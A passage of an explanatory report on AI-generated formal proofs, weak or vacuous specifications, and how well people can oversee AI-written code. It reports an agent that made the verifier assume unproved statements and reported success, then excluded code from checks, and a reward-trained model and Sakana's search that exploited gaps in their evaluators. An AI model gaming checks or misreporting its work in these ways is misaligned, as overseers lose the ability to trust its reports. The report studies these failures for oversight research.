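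The second was an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it follows the behaviour of CPython, the standard implementation. The team ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both, and the results agreed for 99.95 percent. The roughly 850 programs whose results differed were known edge cases. The tests were still useful after the proof because the proof connects the interpreter with a formal description of Python, and only a comparison with CPython can show whether that description is accurate.

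Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude from developments like these that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing specifications and models. Even a detailed specification can miss what its users intended.

### How fast the cost fell

For years the standard example of how much work a proof takes was seL4, a small operating-system kernel that a team in Australia verified in 2009. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), a summary of Kleppmann's article, reports that verifying the kernel's 8,700 lines of C took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years. That is about half a working day per line of C, which is why hardly anyone did the same for ordinary software.

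In September 2025 researchers published a benchmark for "vericoding", their name for having a language model write a program and a proof that the program meets a formal specification. The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications in three languages. The models they tested succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, where a tool fills in many proof steps automatically, but on only 44 percent in Verus, a system for the language Rust, and 27 percent in Lean. Most of these tasks were small, and larger proofs still needed close supervision. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an earlier version of Claude Code that completed many difficult steps alone but needed an expert to manage the project.

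Later projects were larger. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes translating 1,276 statements from a Rocq textbook into Lean, each with a proof that the translation was faithful. Models completed 97 percent without help. People solved six of the hardest in about two person-days, and the models then finished the rest. Theorem estimates that the verification alone would have taken one person two and a half years. In *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a 7,800-line proof about part of a compiler took about 96 hours with AI, compared with several months for a similar proof by hand.

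The closest comparison with seL4 is xv6, since both are operating-system kernels of similar size:

| | seL4 | xv6 | Anthropic and Theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,700 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly | 239 entry points |
| Lines of proof | 200,000 | 1.6 million | About 180 million |
| Work | 20 person-years | 102 days | A few weeks |

The comparison is rough because the theorems differ. The seL4 team designed their kernel with the proof in mind and proved that its C code matched a full description of what the kernel should do. Kaashoek and Zeldovich took a teaching system not designed for verification and proved, among other things, that if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only `hello world` or one of a few listed errors. Their theorem doesn't require any output, so a kernel that froze at startup would satisfy it. They therefore also ran the system to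 check that it prints something. The figures also leave out the cost of computing. Even so, these differences are far too small to explain why the work of verifying a kernel fell from years to months.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich didn't read their 1.6 million lines either, but they planned the proof. They designed its main abstractions and many of its intermediate specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their 2026 paper. They could probably explain why xv6's guarantees to programs hold and which parts of the argument a redesign would break, though they couldn't explain an arbitrary page of the proof.

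Verified software is also easier to change when proofs take little effort. A proof about compiled code applies only to one exact version, so Claude would have to prove the theorem again after any edit. The need for a new proof used to be a strong reason not to edit, but if a proof takes days and needs no expert, maintainers can get one for each release. Correct edits can still degrade the design, as they did with Naur's compiler.

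### Fermat's Last Theorem

In September 2026 Anthropic published another proof that nobody will read in full, a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is a whole number greater than 2. Dozens of Claude agents wrote the proof in 11 days. It has 13 million lines, about 100,000 for every page of the 129-page proof that Andrew Wiles published in 1995, and uses some 29,500 intermediate theorems. During the run, people guided the agents only by occasionally telling them which part to do next.

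Readers have to trust much less here than in the proofs about libraries. The statement involves only whole numbers, addition and powers, and an automatic comparison confirmed that it matches the version in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. If Claude had defined an advanced concept wrongly halfway through, the error might have made the proof harder to finish, but it couldn't have made the theorem false, because the concept doesn't appear in the theorem's statement. But in a theorem about a library, the models of the processor and of Linux are part of the statement, so a mistake in them changes what Claude has proved.

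Mathematicians also understood the argument long before Claude formalised it. Wiles announced a proof in June 1993, and about two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap. Wiles took a year, working partly with Richard Taylor, to find a way round it using an approach he had earlier given up. Others then simplified the proof, and Claude followed one of the simplified versions. People who want to know why the theorem is true can read that version, and the 13 million lines show that it can be made completely rigorous.

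There was no such text to follow for the 239 entry points. A library's developers know why many of its checks are there, but they had never written out a complete argument that it can't crash, and the only one now is in Rocq. It contains reasons, such as the fact that a certain index always stays below a certain length, and a maintainer would find some of them useful, but they are scattered among hundreds of thousands of lines that Claude wrote for the kernel to check. Anthropic thinks that in mathematics a formal proof should not replace an explanation people can follow, and it expects the two to appear together. A library's maintainers would also need such an explanation before they could use the proof to decide which checks they can safely remove.

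## An audit of AI-written code that passed the verifier

Anthropic's proofs for 123 libraries took their specifications from existing fuzz tests. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) objects that each such test covers only one way of using a library. A new program usually needs its own specification, and AI systems increasingly write the specification as well as the code and the proof.

The proof is now often the easiest of these. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 theorems about the 1,007 programs in the VeriContest benchmark, at a median cost of $1.20 each. Experts had already reviewed the benchmark's specifications. Writing specifications is harder. *AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on a set of programming problems, Claude Opus 5's first attempt at a program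 was acceptable 93.0 percent of the time, but its first attempt at a specification was acceptable only 57.7 percent of the time.

In November 2026, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues published *Verified but Vacuous*, an audit of thousands of AI-written programs that a verifier had accepted. They wanted to know what the proofs established.

### Acceptance, binding and fidelity

The programs are in Dafny, a language for writing code together with its specification. A Dafny method can have a postcondition, which follows the word `ensures` and states what must be true of the result. Dafny tries to prove it for every allowed input. If a method has no postcondition, Dafny still proves that the code finishes and never reads outside an array, but not that the answer is right.

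Many systems keep the specification in a separate file, which defines a named condition that the code's postcondition is meant to use. Vempaty and colleagues therefore distinguish acceptance, binding and fidelity. A program passes acceptance if Dafny accepts it. It passes binding if at least one postcondition mentions a condition from the separate specification, which a simple script can check in a hundredth of a second. The specification has fidelity if it captures what the user wanted. Tests can give evidence of this but can't prove it.

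Their example is a method that should return the largest number in a list. In outline, the faulty version looks like this:

```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, result: int)
{
  result >= 0
}

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, result)
{
  result := 0;
}
```

For the list [5, 3, 7] this method returns 0. Dafny accepts it because MaxCorrect requires only that the result isn't negative, and its reassuring name has no effect on the proof. The binding check also passes, because the postcondition mentions MaxCorrect.

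This specification is vacuous, since a program can satisfy it without looking at the list. It is also too strict in one respect. The largest number in [−5, −3] is −3, which is negative, so Dafny would reject a correct method while accepting the one that always returns 0. A better condition is:

```
result in nums && forall n :: n in nums ==> n <= result
```

Both halves are necessary. Without the first, 100 would be an acceptable answer for [5, 3, 7], and without the second, 3 would be. The method also needs a precondition that the list isn't empty, because an empty list has no largest number.

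Vempaty and colleagues give another version in which MaxCorrect is properly defined but the method has no postcondition. Dafny accepts this too, because the definition is unused in its own file, but the binding check catches it.

### Accepted programs with no postcondition

The audit's first experiment reproduced a system that Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula had published in 2025, which writes programs in Dafny and then translates them into Python. Claude Opus 4.7 made ten attempts at every problem in three collections of programming exercises:

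| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by Dafny | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Share of accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Share of accepted programs that pass the binding check | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, Dafny accepted 1,625 programs, and only about 31 of them had a proof tied to the separate specification.

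Most of the programs were nevertheless good. On HumanEval, 92.6 percent of attempts passed the standard tests and 77.4 percent passed a stricter set. But only those tests showed that the programs gave right answers. Although 99.1 percent of the programs were "verified", which would lead a reader to expect much more, Dafny had proved little about most of them except that they would finish without certain kinds of error.

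The system's prompt largely explains the result. It includes a worked example, copied from the original system, that has no postcondition and instead lists some expected answers. Dafny assumes these answers are correct during the proof and checks them only when the program runs. Claude followed the pattern. Vempaty and colleagues therefore put the blame on the practice of reporting acceptance rates as if they measured correctness, rather than on the system. They didn't try a prompt that asked for postconditions, so the 1.9 percent doesn't measure how often an AI system would write an empty specification when asked for a real one.

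The binding check is also crude, because it only looks for a name. It would reject the postcondition `result == 2 * x` for a method that doubles a number, even though that specification is complete, and it would accept a named condition that is always true. This flaw doesn't affect the figures on whether programs had any postcondition at all, and on HumanEval 94.7 percent of accepted programs had none.

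### Good programs with bad specifications

For the second experiment, Vempaty and colleagues used their own system, in which separate AI agents write the specification, the code and the proof. The system enforces the binding check and translates the finished programs into Rust. They ran the fully verified programs on tests that the agents had not seen. On one benchmark, 124 of 1,080 programs failed (11.5 percent), and on part of VeriContest, 229 of 1,545 failed (14.8 percent).

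A program with a valid proof can fail a test because its specification is wrong, or because of a mistake in the translation to Rust, in the code that connects the program to the tests, or in the tests themselves. Vempaty and colleagues did not separate these causes, so wrong specifications may not explain every failure. The rates also apply only to their design, and a system with different checks could do much better or worse.

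The team also tested the specifications of the 1,316 VeriContest programs that had passed the hidden tests. They turned each postcondition into a small program to see whether it accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones, and compared the preconditions with the benchmark's. More worryingly, only 535 programs (40.7 percent) passed all these checks. The rest seemed to work, but their specifications were wrong or at least different from the benchmark's.

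A weak specification does no harm while the program is correct, but the verifier may miss errors that later edits introduce. For example, if a correct version of Max had the specification `result >= 0` and only received positive numbers, a maintainer could break the method completely and still get a valid proof.

*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems with different AI systems and a different verifier, Verus. Of 7,081 accepted programs, 23.6 percent had specifications that gave the wrong verdict on at least one example. Strictly vacuous specifications, which allow every output or no input, were rare, at about 1.5 percent. More often, a specification left out a requirement. One program was supposed to return a shortest list from a collection, but its specification fixed only the length of the result, so given [1, 2] and [3], it allowed [9].

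Only 42.3 percent of the programs passed all of that study's checks. The true share of good specifications is probably higher, because many programs failed only because Verus could not prove their specification equivalent to a reference, and a failed proof doesn't show that the two differ. The team also reviewed 61 references that looked suspicious and found likely defects in 36.

Better models may not solve this on their own. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) reports that stronger models write more specifications that a verifier can process, but that faithfulness to the request doesn't improve at the same rate. Training can make the problem worse. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model whose reward depended on acceptance by the verifier. In one task, the specification happened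 to contain a helper function that computed the answer, so the model wrote a program that called it. Sakana's search for fast kernels had exploited its evaluator in a similar way, and a formal proof doesn't prevent this if the gap is in the specification.

### An encoder that worked for one size

Weak specifications also caused trouble in a project on security software, where mistakes are more serious than in programming exercises. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes nearly 78,000 lines of SPARK code, almost all written by AI agents. SPARK is a subset of the Ada language designed for proof, and its verifier, GNATprove, generated 49,280 statements about the code and proved them all. A human supervisor gave directions and reviewed the results but wrote no code or proofs for the agents.

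One component was FrodoKEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key and is designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. Its smallest size packs two bits of a secret into each of 64 numbers, the middle size three and the largest four. The agent's encoder always used two bits, which is wrong for the two larger sizes. GNATprove did not flag the error, and the smallest size passed its tests.

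Known-answer tests, which pair published inputs with the exact outputs a correct implementation must produce, exposed the mistake at the larger sizes. Philipp presents the case as a correct proof of a wrong specification, but the specification was perhaps more incomplete than wrong. For FrodoKEM, the agents had proved only that the code was free of run-time errors such as overflow, so no theorem covered what the encoder should output. A fuller specification might not have helped if the same agent had written it, since it could have included the same mistake, that every size used two bits, and the agent could then have proved that the code met it. The published answers were useful because they came from people who knew the standard and did not depend on the agent's reading of it.

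The agents made another such mistake in SSH, a protocol for secure connections between computers. SSH calculates encryption keys by combining several values in a fixed order, and the agent's code swapped two of them. Every proof succeeded. When the team tested the code against OpenSSH, an independent implementation, the two computers appeared to connect, but the first encrypted message failed. If both computers had run the agent's code, the message would have gone through, because both would have calculated the same wrong keys.

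An overseer also has to check what the proofs assume. Early in the project, an agent that couldn't prove some statements told GNATprove to assume them and reported success. Human review caught this, and new instructions forbade it. The agent later excluded code from verification in many places instead. Philipp could not ban all exclusions, because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, has to be excluded.

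### Translating specifications back into English

One remedy is to ask another AI model whether the specification matches the user's request. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) found that the model missed 26 percent of the bad specifications that could be exposed by running them on examples. One likely reason is that reading "sort a list" biases the model toward interpreting the specification as one for sorting.

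Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, deal with this by splitting the work between two models. One translates the specification into plain English without seeing the request. The other compares the translation with the request without seeing the specification. For example, one request was to remove the front element of an array and return the rest. The specification contained this postcondition:

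```
ensures a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]
```

The translation described the result as containing "all elements except the last one", and the comparing model immediately detected that the omitted element was at the wrong end. The faulty specification for Max would translate as "the result is not negative", which is clearly not a request for the largest number.

The team tested claimcheck on 3,234 pairs of requests and formal statements in four languages. Some pairs didn't match because the team or earlier researchers had altered one side. In others, the team had rewritten the formal statement without changing its meaning, so a model couldn't score well just by noticing that someone had edited it. The scores below average the percentage of good specifications accepted and the percentage of bad ones rejected, so random guessing would score 50:

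| | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model sees both texts | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| The same, with advice on what to look for | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

Keeping the request from the translator seems to matter. When the translator could see it, claimcheck caught 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points fewer of the bad specifications. But the advantage of two steps depends on which model compares the texts. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 91.4 and 94.8 when it compared both texts directly. With advice on what to look for, it did about as well as in a two-step version.

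These results are good enough to save people a lot of reading. On Dafny, claimcheck accepted about 92 percent of good specifications and caught about 94 percent of bad ones. Suppose a company has 1,000 specifications, of which 100 are wrong. At those rates, claimcheck would flag about 170 for people to inspect, including all but five or six of the wrong ones.

The rates would probably be worse in practice. All the specifications in the test were short, and many of the bad ones were easy to spot. In Isabelle and Rocq, most bad specifications were the opposite of the original statement. Claimcheck also depends on how detailed the request is. Someone who asks an agent to "implement FrodoKEM" hasn't specified the number of bits, so a translation that mentions two bits doesn't contradict the request.

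### Asking the user

Sometimes the request itself is unclear. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example of removing duplicates from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. This could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4]. A specification for either would match the words of the request. Lahiri argues that only the user can say which is correct.

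Intent formalization is Lahiri's name for turning informal requests into specifications that a computer can check. These range from a few test cases to full logical specifications, and a user can choose how much precision is worth the effort. Much of the work concerns how to tell whether a specification is good. In one case, expert reviewers had given a "strong" rating to a specification for finding the common elements of two arrays. It required only that every element of the result occur in both arrays, with no repeats, so an empty list always satisfied it. An automatic method found the error by replacing correct answers with wrong ones and checking whether the specification rejected them.

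A system called TiCoder generates several programs for the same request, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user about those inputs. If the request is to find the shared elements of two lists, TiCoder might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. A user who wants each shared element only once says no, and TiCoder discards the programs that repeat it. In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written programs they judged correctly from 40 to 84 percent.

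The effect is large, but the study was small and used short exercises. Lahiri lists larger systems as an open problem and asks what a postcondition would mean for a machine-learning pipeline. Examples of correct output would not help with something like the Lion optimizer, because nobody knows in advance what the trained weights should be.

In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) have a model write each specification twice, in two formal languages designed to need differently structured answers, and accept it only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. Taking a vote among ordinary attempts is less reliable because models repeat their mistakes. On one task, 8 of 30 attempts made the same error and only 5 were correct. Compared with the best alternative, the method increased the share of accepted specifications that were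 correct by 12.0 percent on one benchmark and 42.9 percent on another. When the two versions differ, the request may be ambiguous, in which case somebody has to ask the user what they meant.

### Judging a specification without knowing the code

All these remedies depend at some point on a person who knows what the program is for. A reviewer can reject `result >= 0` just by knowing what "largest" means and being able to read one line of Dafny. To notice what was missing for FrodoKEM, a reviewer has to know that its sizes use different numbers of bits. Neither task requires knowing how the code works. Understanding the problem is often much easier than understanding the code. The specification of sorting, for instance, is the same for AlphaDev's routine as for any other.

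Reading formal specifications is also a skill, and many people lack it. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people specifications for robots playing capture the flag and asked whether every plan that met a given specification would win. Participants chose the right one of three possible answers 45 percent of the time. They were usually right about specifications that guaranteed a win but usually wrong about ones that allowed a loss, which is the worse mistake for an overseer. People who knew formal methods did better on average but were particularly prone to overconfidence.

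An English version of the formulas did not help significantly. But it kept their nested structure, so readers still had to work through the same logic. A short summary like claimcheck's or concrete examples like TiCoder's might be easier to judge. The experiment's specifications also used a logic about events over time, which is harder to follow than a condition on a list.

*LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*, a practitioner's newsletter from March 2026, describes what can happen when beginners let AI write their specifications. One project's specification defined a rule that allowed an import if it was signed or if the policy permitted unsigned imports. It then checked that the rule allowed signed imports, which could never fail because the definition guarantees it. The writer could usually get more useful specifications from the same kind of AI model than clients could, and wonders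 how much these models help people who don't already know formal methods. Expert review is still worthwhile after automatic checks. In *AuXSpec*, Wang and colleagues found errors in 21 of 300 problems whose specifications and code had passed both tests and AI judges.

A reviewer who knows the problem can judge the specification of a whole program, but judging the specifications of its parts can require reading the code. For example, AlphaDev's shortened sorting routine has a precondition, and a reviewer can tell whether it is reasonable only by finding out from the code which step runs before the routine. If a proof covers the whole program, people can leave such internal conditions to the checker. Philipp's SSH software had proofs only about its parts. In a system like that, someone has to know the design well enough to say what each part must guarantee to the others.

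## Experiments on whether readable or provable code is also understood

Experiments offer only modest support for the idea that an overseer can get to know a design well through code that is easy to read or easy to prove correct. Researchers have tested parts of this idea by measuring how well people handle short programs, but most of the experiments measure something less than understanding.

### How researchers measure comprehension

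Buse and Weimer, whose definition of readability De Silva and colleagues use, asked 121 computer science students to rate the readability of 100 pieces of Java code from 1 to 5. The pieces had 5 to 13 lines, and Buse and Weimer had removed most of the context and algorithmic difficulty, so the ratings mainly reflect surface features.

Other researchers ask people questions about what the code does, time how long they take, or record physical signals with eye trackers, scalp electrodes or brain scanners. With brain scanners, researchers treat changes in the activity of certain regions as a sign of concentration.

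These measures don't always agree. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020) used about 24,000 measurements from ten studies to test a popular formula that scores code by its loops and conditions, with extra points for nesting. People took longer over code with higher scores and rated it as harder, but the results for correct answers and physical signals were mixed. The paper concludes that nobody knew how the measures were related.

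People are particularly poor judges of whether they have understood code. Scalabrino and colleagues showed 50 Java methods from open-source projects to 50 students and 13 professional developers, asked whether they understood each one, and tested them with three questions about it. People said they understood the method in 304 of 440 cases. Of those 304, they answered all three questions correctly in 77, two in 138, and one or none in 89 (29 percent). An overseer who only asks reviewers whether they understood some code should expect errors of this kind.

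### Comparing the measures with expert judgment

Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*, compared common measures with the judgment of five experienced software engineers. The engineers ranked eight Java methods, each 18 to 22 lines long, from easiest to hardest to understand. They did this in three rounds, with a chance to read one another's anonymous reasons and change their minds. Eight methods make 28 pairs, and the number of pairs on which the engineers contradicted each other fell from 13 to 4. The team then had 44 students work on the same methods and ranked the methods by each of 14 measures. These are some of the results:

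| Measure taken from students | Agreement with the engineers |
|---|---|
| Time to predict the output for a given input | 0.86 |
| Time to write a summary | 0.71 |
| Rating of how hard the task was | 0.64 |
| Rating of how hard the method was | 0.50 |
| Reading time before the questions | 0.50 |
| Time to answer a question about syntax | −0.21 |
| Correctness on a question about syntax | −0.37 |

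A score of 1 means the measure puts the methods in the same order as the engineers did, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. The top score of 0.86 means agreement on about 26 of the 28 pairs.

One of the eight methods checks whether a project name is valid. For the output question, students had to say what it returns for the name "al_" when names can have at most ten characters. For the syntax question, they had to say whether the length limit appears in a condition. A student can answer the syntax question by searching for the limit's name, without working out what the method does. This probably explains why syntax questions did so badly. Arvan and colleagues warn that some earlier studies used only such questions.

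With only eight methods, chance could explain many of these scores, and only the five highest of the 14 are statistically significant. Also, the engineers judged how hard the code was, which doesn't test whether anyone understood it.

A deeper problem with the best measure is that predicting an output quickly is good evidence that code is readable but much weaker evidence that the reader understands it. The task requires a person to follow each line, as in the table that traces −5, 0 and 5 through Massalin's sign function. Someone who can do this may still have no idea why the code works or what would break it.

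### Whether code that is easy to prove is easy to understand

Verification experts often say that simple code is easier for both people and proof tools to work with. The manual of the Checker Framework, which verifies Java code, advises programmers to simplify code that triggers unexpected warnings, because the new version will probably be easier for people to understand too.

For example, suppose a program has to read an element of an array that may be too short. It can check the position before reading, or it can read anyway and catch the resulting error. Both versions behave the same, but in the second, the out-of-bounds access happens before the program recovers. Few verifiers can handle that, and a human reader also has more to work out.

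*On the Relationship between Code Verifiability and Understandability* (Feldman, Kellogg and Chaparro, 2023) was the first study to test the experts' belief against data. It used 211 pieces of Java code, averaging 17 lines, from six earlier studies. In those studies, 364 people had supplied 18,005 measurements of 20 kinds, including ratings, answers, times and brain scans.

The team ran four verification tools on the code: Infer, the Checker Framework, the Java Typestate Checker and OpenJML. These tools look for errors such as reading outside an array, and generally warn about any they can't prove impossible. The team inspected 344 of the 2,201 warnings and found no definite bugs. It therefore treated each warning as a tool's failure to prove a fact required to rule out an error, and took more warnings to mean more work for anyone trying to verify the code.

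Across the six studies, the correlation between ease of verification and ease of comprehension was 0.23, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. This means that one accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in the other. If both measures follow a bell curve, then of two pieces of code picked at random, the one with fewer warnings will be easier to understand about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

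The true correlation may be even weaker. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.03 to 0.46, so the data are compatible with no correlation. A weak link still seems more likely than none, because 13 of the 20 kinds of measurement fitted the hypothesis, only three went against it, and the eight strongest correlations all fitted it.

The link between warnings and understanding is nearly absent in the data that most resemble real work. Scalabrino's study had the longest methods, up to 75 lines, and was the only one with professional developers. In that study, the number of warnings was almost unrelated to whether people said they understood a method, how well they answered questions about it, or how long they took (rank correlations of 0.01 to 0.05). Much stronger correlations, of 0.34 to 0.43, came from a study in which 41 students predicted the output of 23 short algorithms.

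Feldman and colleagues also had very little verified code to study. Of the 211 pieces, 190 drew a warning from at least one tool. The other 21 had only passed checks for common errors and had not been proved to give right answers. The results are therefore about how much help code needs to be verified.

That distinction has become more important since AI systems began writing proofs. When a proof took years, engineers had a strong reason to keep code simple enough to verify, which may also have helped people who read it later. If a machine can easily verify awkward code, a proof is weaker evidence that the code is simple.

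A correlation also can't show that rewriting code for a verifier makes the code clearer, because complexity may make code hard for both people and tools, as Feldman and colleagues suspect. A research project described by the New Jersey Institute of Technology aims to establish whether the relationship is causal.

### A follow-up with prediction models

If warnings carry useful information about comprehension, they should help predict which code people will find hard. In *Verifier Warnings Do Not Improve Comprehensibility Prediction*, De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro (2026) tested this on the two largest of the six datasets. They first trained six types of machine-learning model to predict five measures of comprehension from features of the code, such as its length and number of loops, and facts about the reader, such as years of experience. They then added the number of warnings as an input.

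Only 10 to 13 of the 30 combinations of model and measure improved, depending on how the predictions were scored, and most of those gains were small enough to be due to chance. The rest stayed the same or got worse. This counts against using warnings as a practical gauge of comprehension, but it is not strong evidence that the two are unrelated, because the models were poor to begin with. Nearly half did worse than a naive baseline before or after the addition. When the team reran the verification tools, it also found that some of the original warnings were about placeholder code that the 2023 team had added to make the fragments compile.

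Models do better when they only have to say which of two pieces of code is easier to understand, or that the two are about equal. In their other paper, De Silva and colleagues report that such models beat simple baselines in 96.8 percent of configurations when predicting people's average judgments. This could help a reviewer choose between two versions of an AI-written function, though even the easier version may be hard to understand.

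### Learning a library with and without AI

Programmers have traditionally come to understand code by writing it, and they may lose that understanding if an AI system writes it for them. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this in a randomized trial, which Anthropic presents as its own research. They recruited 52 software engineers, mostly junior, who had used Python at least weekly for over a year but did not know Trio. Trio is a Python library for asynchronous programming, in which a program does other work while it waits for something such as a download.

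After a ten-minute warm-up, everyone had 35 minutes to write two features with Trio. Both groups had starter code and a short explanation of the concepts they needed. One group also had an AI assistant that could see their code and would write the correct solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, which focused on finding errors, reading code and understanding the library's concepts, the skills the researchers considered most important for overseeing AI-written code. Participants knew there would be a quiz, but the researchers had encouraged them to work as fast as possible.

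The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67 percent. This difference is about three-quarters of a standard deviation, so a randomly chosen person from the group without AI would outscore a randomly chosen AI user about 70 percent of the time. The gap was widest on the questions about finding errors. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant, and the two-minute difference could easily be chance.

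The averages hide large differences in how people used the assistant. The researchers watched screen recordings and sorted participants into six groups:

| How they used AI | People | Minutes taken | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked about it until they understood | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
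| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had AI find and fix their errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three groups averaged about 69 percent, roughly the same as those who worked without AI. The two people with the highest scores had the AI write the code, as the fourth group did, but then asked follow-up questions. They took about four and a half minutes longer than the fourth group and scored more than twice as high.

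The follow-up questions may not have caused the higher scores. Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned people to work with or without AI, but the participants chose how to use it, and those who ask good questions may learn more under any conditions. Two people are also far too few to establish that one method is best. The comparison between people working with and without AI is much more reliable, but they took the quiz minutes after the task, and nobody knows how long the gap in scores would last.

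The engineers who handed the whole task to the AI are the most worrying case for oversight. They finished first and met few or no errors, so anyone judging by their output would have had no reason for concern. The code was readable and in a language they used every week, but they did badly on questions about Trio, the library it relied on, and would probably have struggled to say what was wrong if the code had failed. The group without AI made more mistakes with Trio and had to correct these themselves, which the researchers think is how they got better at finding errors.

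### Tools for checking AI-written code

Some tools are meant to make code easier to check by changing what people have to read. In *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026) translate AI-written Python into structured English. A line of the translation might be "Normalize input_values with scale = 2.0 then return to normalized". The approach is named after literate programming, an older practice of presenting a program in a form that explains it to human readers.

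Most of the translation follows fixed rules, so it should not hide a mistake the way a loose summary might. A language model supplies short phrases for some parts, such as calls to outside libraries. The system then compares the English with the user's request, highlights lines that may not match, and asks the user what they intended. Another tool then searches for inputs that break the properties the user has approved. It searches only up to a limit, so a program that passes is better tested but not verified.

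The researchers first checked whether errors would be visible in the English. They judged that 156 of 191 bugs in programs by DeepSeek V4 Flash would be visible, as would 169 of 203 in programs by Claude Opus 4.7, or a little over 80 percent for each model. The largest group of visible bugs, more than 40 percent, arose because the request had left something open and the model had guessed. For example, a program might drop records that the user wanted to keep, which the user can spot without knowing Python. The hidden bugs mostly involved details of Python and its libraries, such as what a function returns in an unusual case.

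With the system's help, the share of programs that passed all their tests rose from 28.7–73.2 percent to 65.4–93.5 percent, depending on the model and benchmark. But most of the "users" in this experiment were language models with access to a correct version of the program, so they always had an exact standard to work from, whereas real users often don't know exactly what they want.

Yuan and colleagues also ran a study with eight people, four professional programmers and four with little programming experience. Each worked on eight tasks, using the new system for two tasks and three rival systems for the other six. The participants' results with the new system were in line with the simulations, and they rated it well. But the AI model's first attempt had failed on every task, so the study could not show how often people would object to a program that was already correct.

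Another tool helps people write the specifications themselves. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) describes a trial with seven master's students who had six weeks' experience of Dafny. With the tool, they succeeded in 18 of 21 tasks (85.7 percent). Each task included tests that would pass only if the specification was correct. The researchers measured success, time and how usable the students found the tool, but a student could do well on all three without being able to explain the conditions that Dafny had accepted.

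Both tools may well help people accept good code and reject bad code, but neither trial measured whether users could later explain why a program was built the way it was, or change it safely.

### Few tests of design rationale

The wider literature has the same gap. Arvan and colleagues counted the tasks in comprehension studies published up to March 2026. Participants predicted a program's output in 30 studies and wrote a summary in 25, but they extended the code in only four and restructured it in three. The team also sorted 111 questions from earlier studies into categories. Of these, 34 were about what happens when the program runs and 30 were about its syntax, but there was no category for why a programmer had chosen one design over another.

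It is hard to ask such questions about short code. A method of about 20 lines that checks a project name has few design decisions worth explaining, and researchers often choose self-contained methods so that participants don't need to know the surrounding project. The code in these experiments is far simpler than Naur's compiler, whose structure its new maintainers failed to grasp even with the full text and documentation. About 90 percent of the studies in one survey included students, who read code differently from professionals. People wrote most of the code in the older datasets, so the results may not apply to programs produced by a search or a language model.

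A more direct experiment could give programmers a small program, AlphaDev's sorting routine, which omits a copy because an earlier step has already put two of the numbers in order. One group would get only the code, another would also get a machine-checked proof that it sorts correctly, and a third would get the code with an explanation of why the copy can be omitted. Everyone would then adapt the routine to a new use or decide which steps they could safely swap. Researchers could also record how confident people were, because a proof might lead some of them to read the code less carefully before changing it.

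## A proposal to require proof: guaranteed safe AI

Someone deciding whether an AI system is safe to use may not need to know why it works if there is a proof that it is safe, although a programmer who has to change the design does. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of sufficiently dangerous systems should provide a quantitative safety guarantee. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI.

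Dalrymple and colleagues start from the limits of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, but users got around its safety measures within a day. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without failing, they write, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. That is fair but weak evidence, since a car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37 percent chance of covering a million miles without failing. The result also stops applying if conditions change, for example because other drivers learn to bully cautious self-driving cars.

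### A world model, a specification and a verifier

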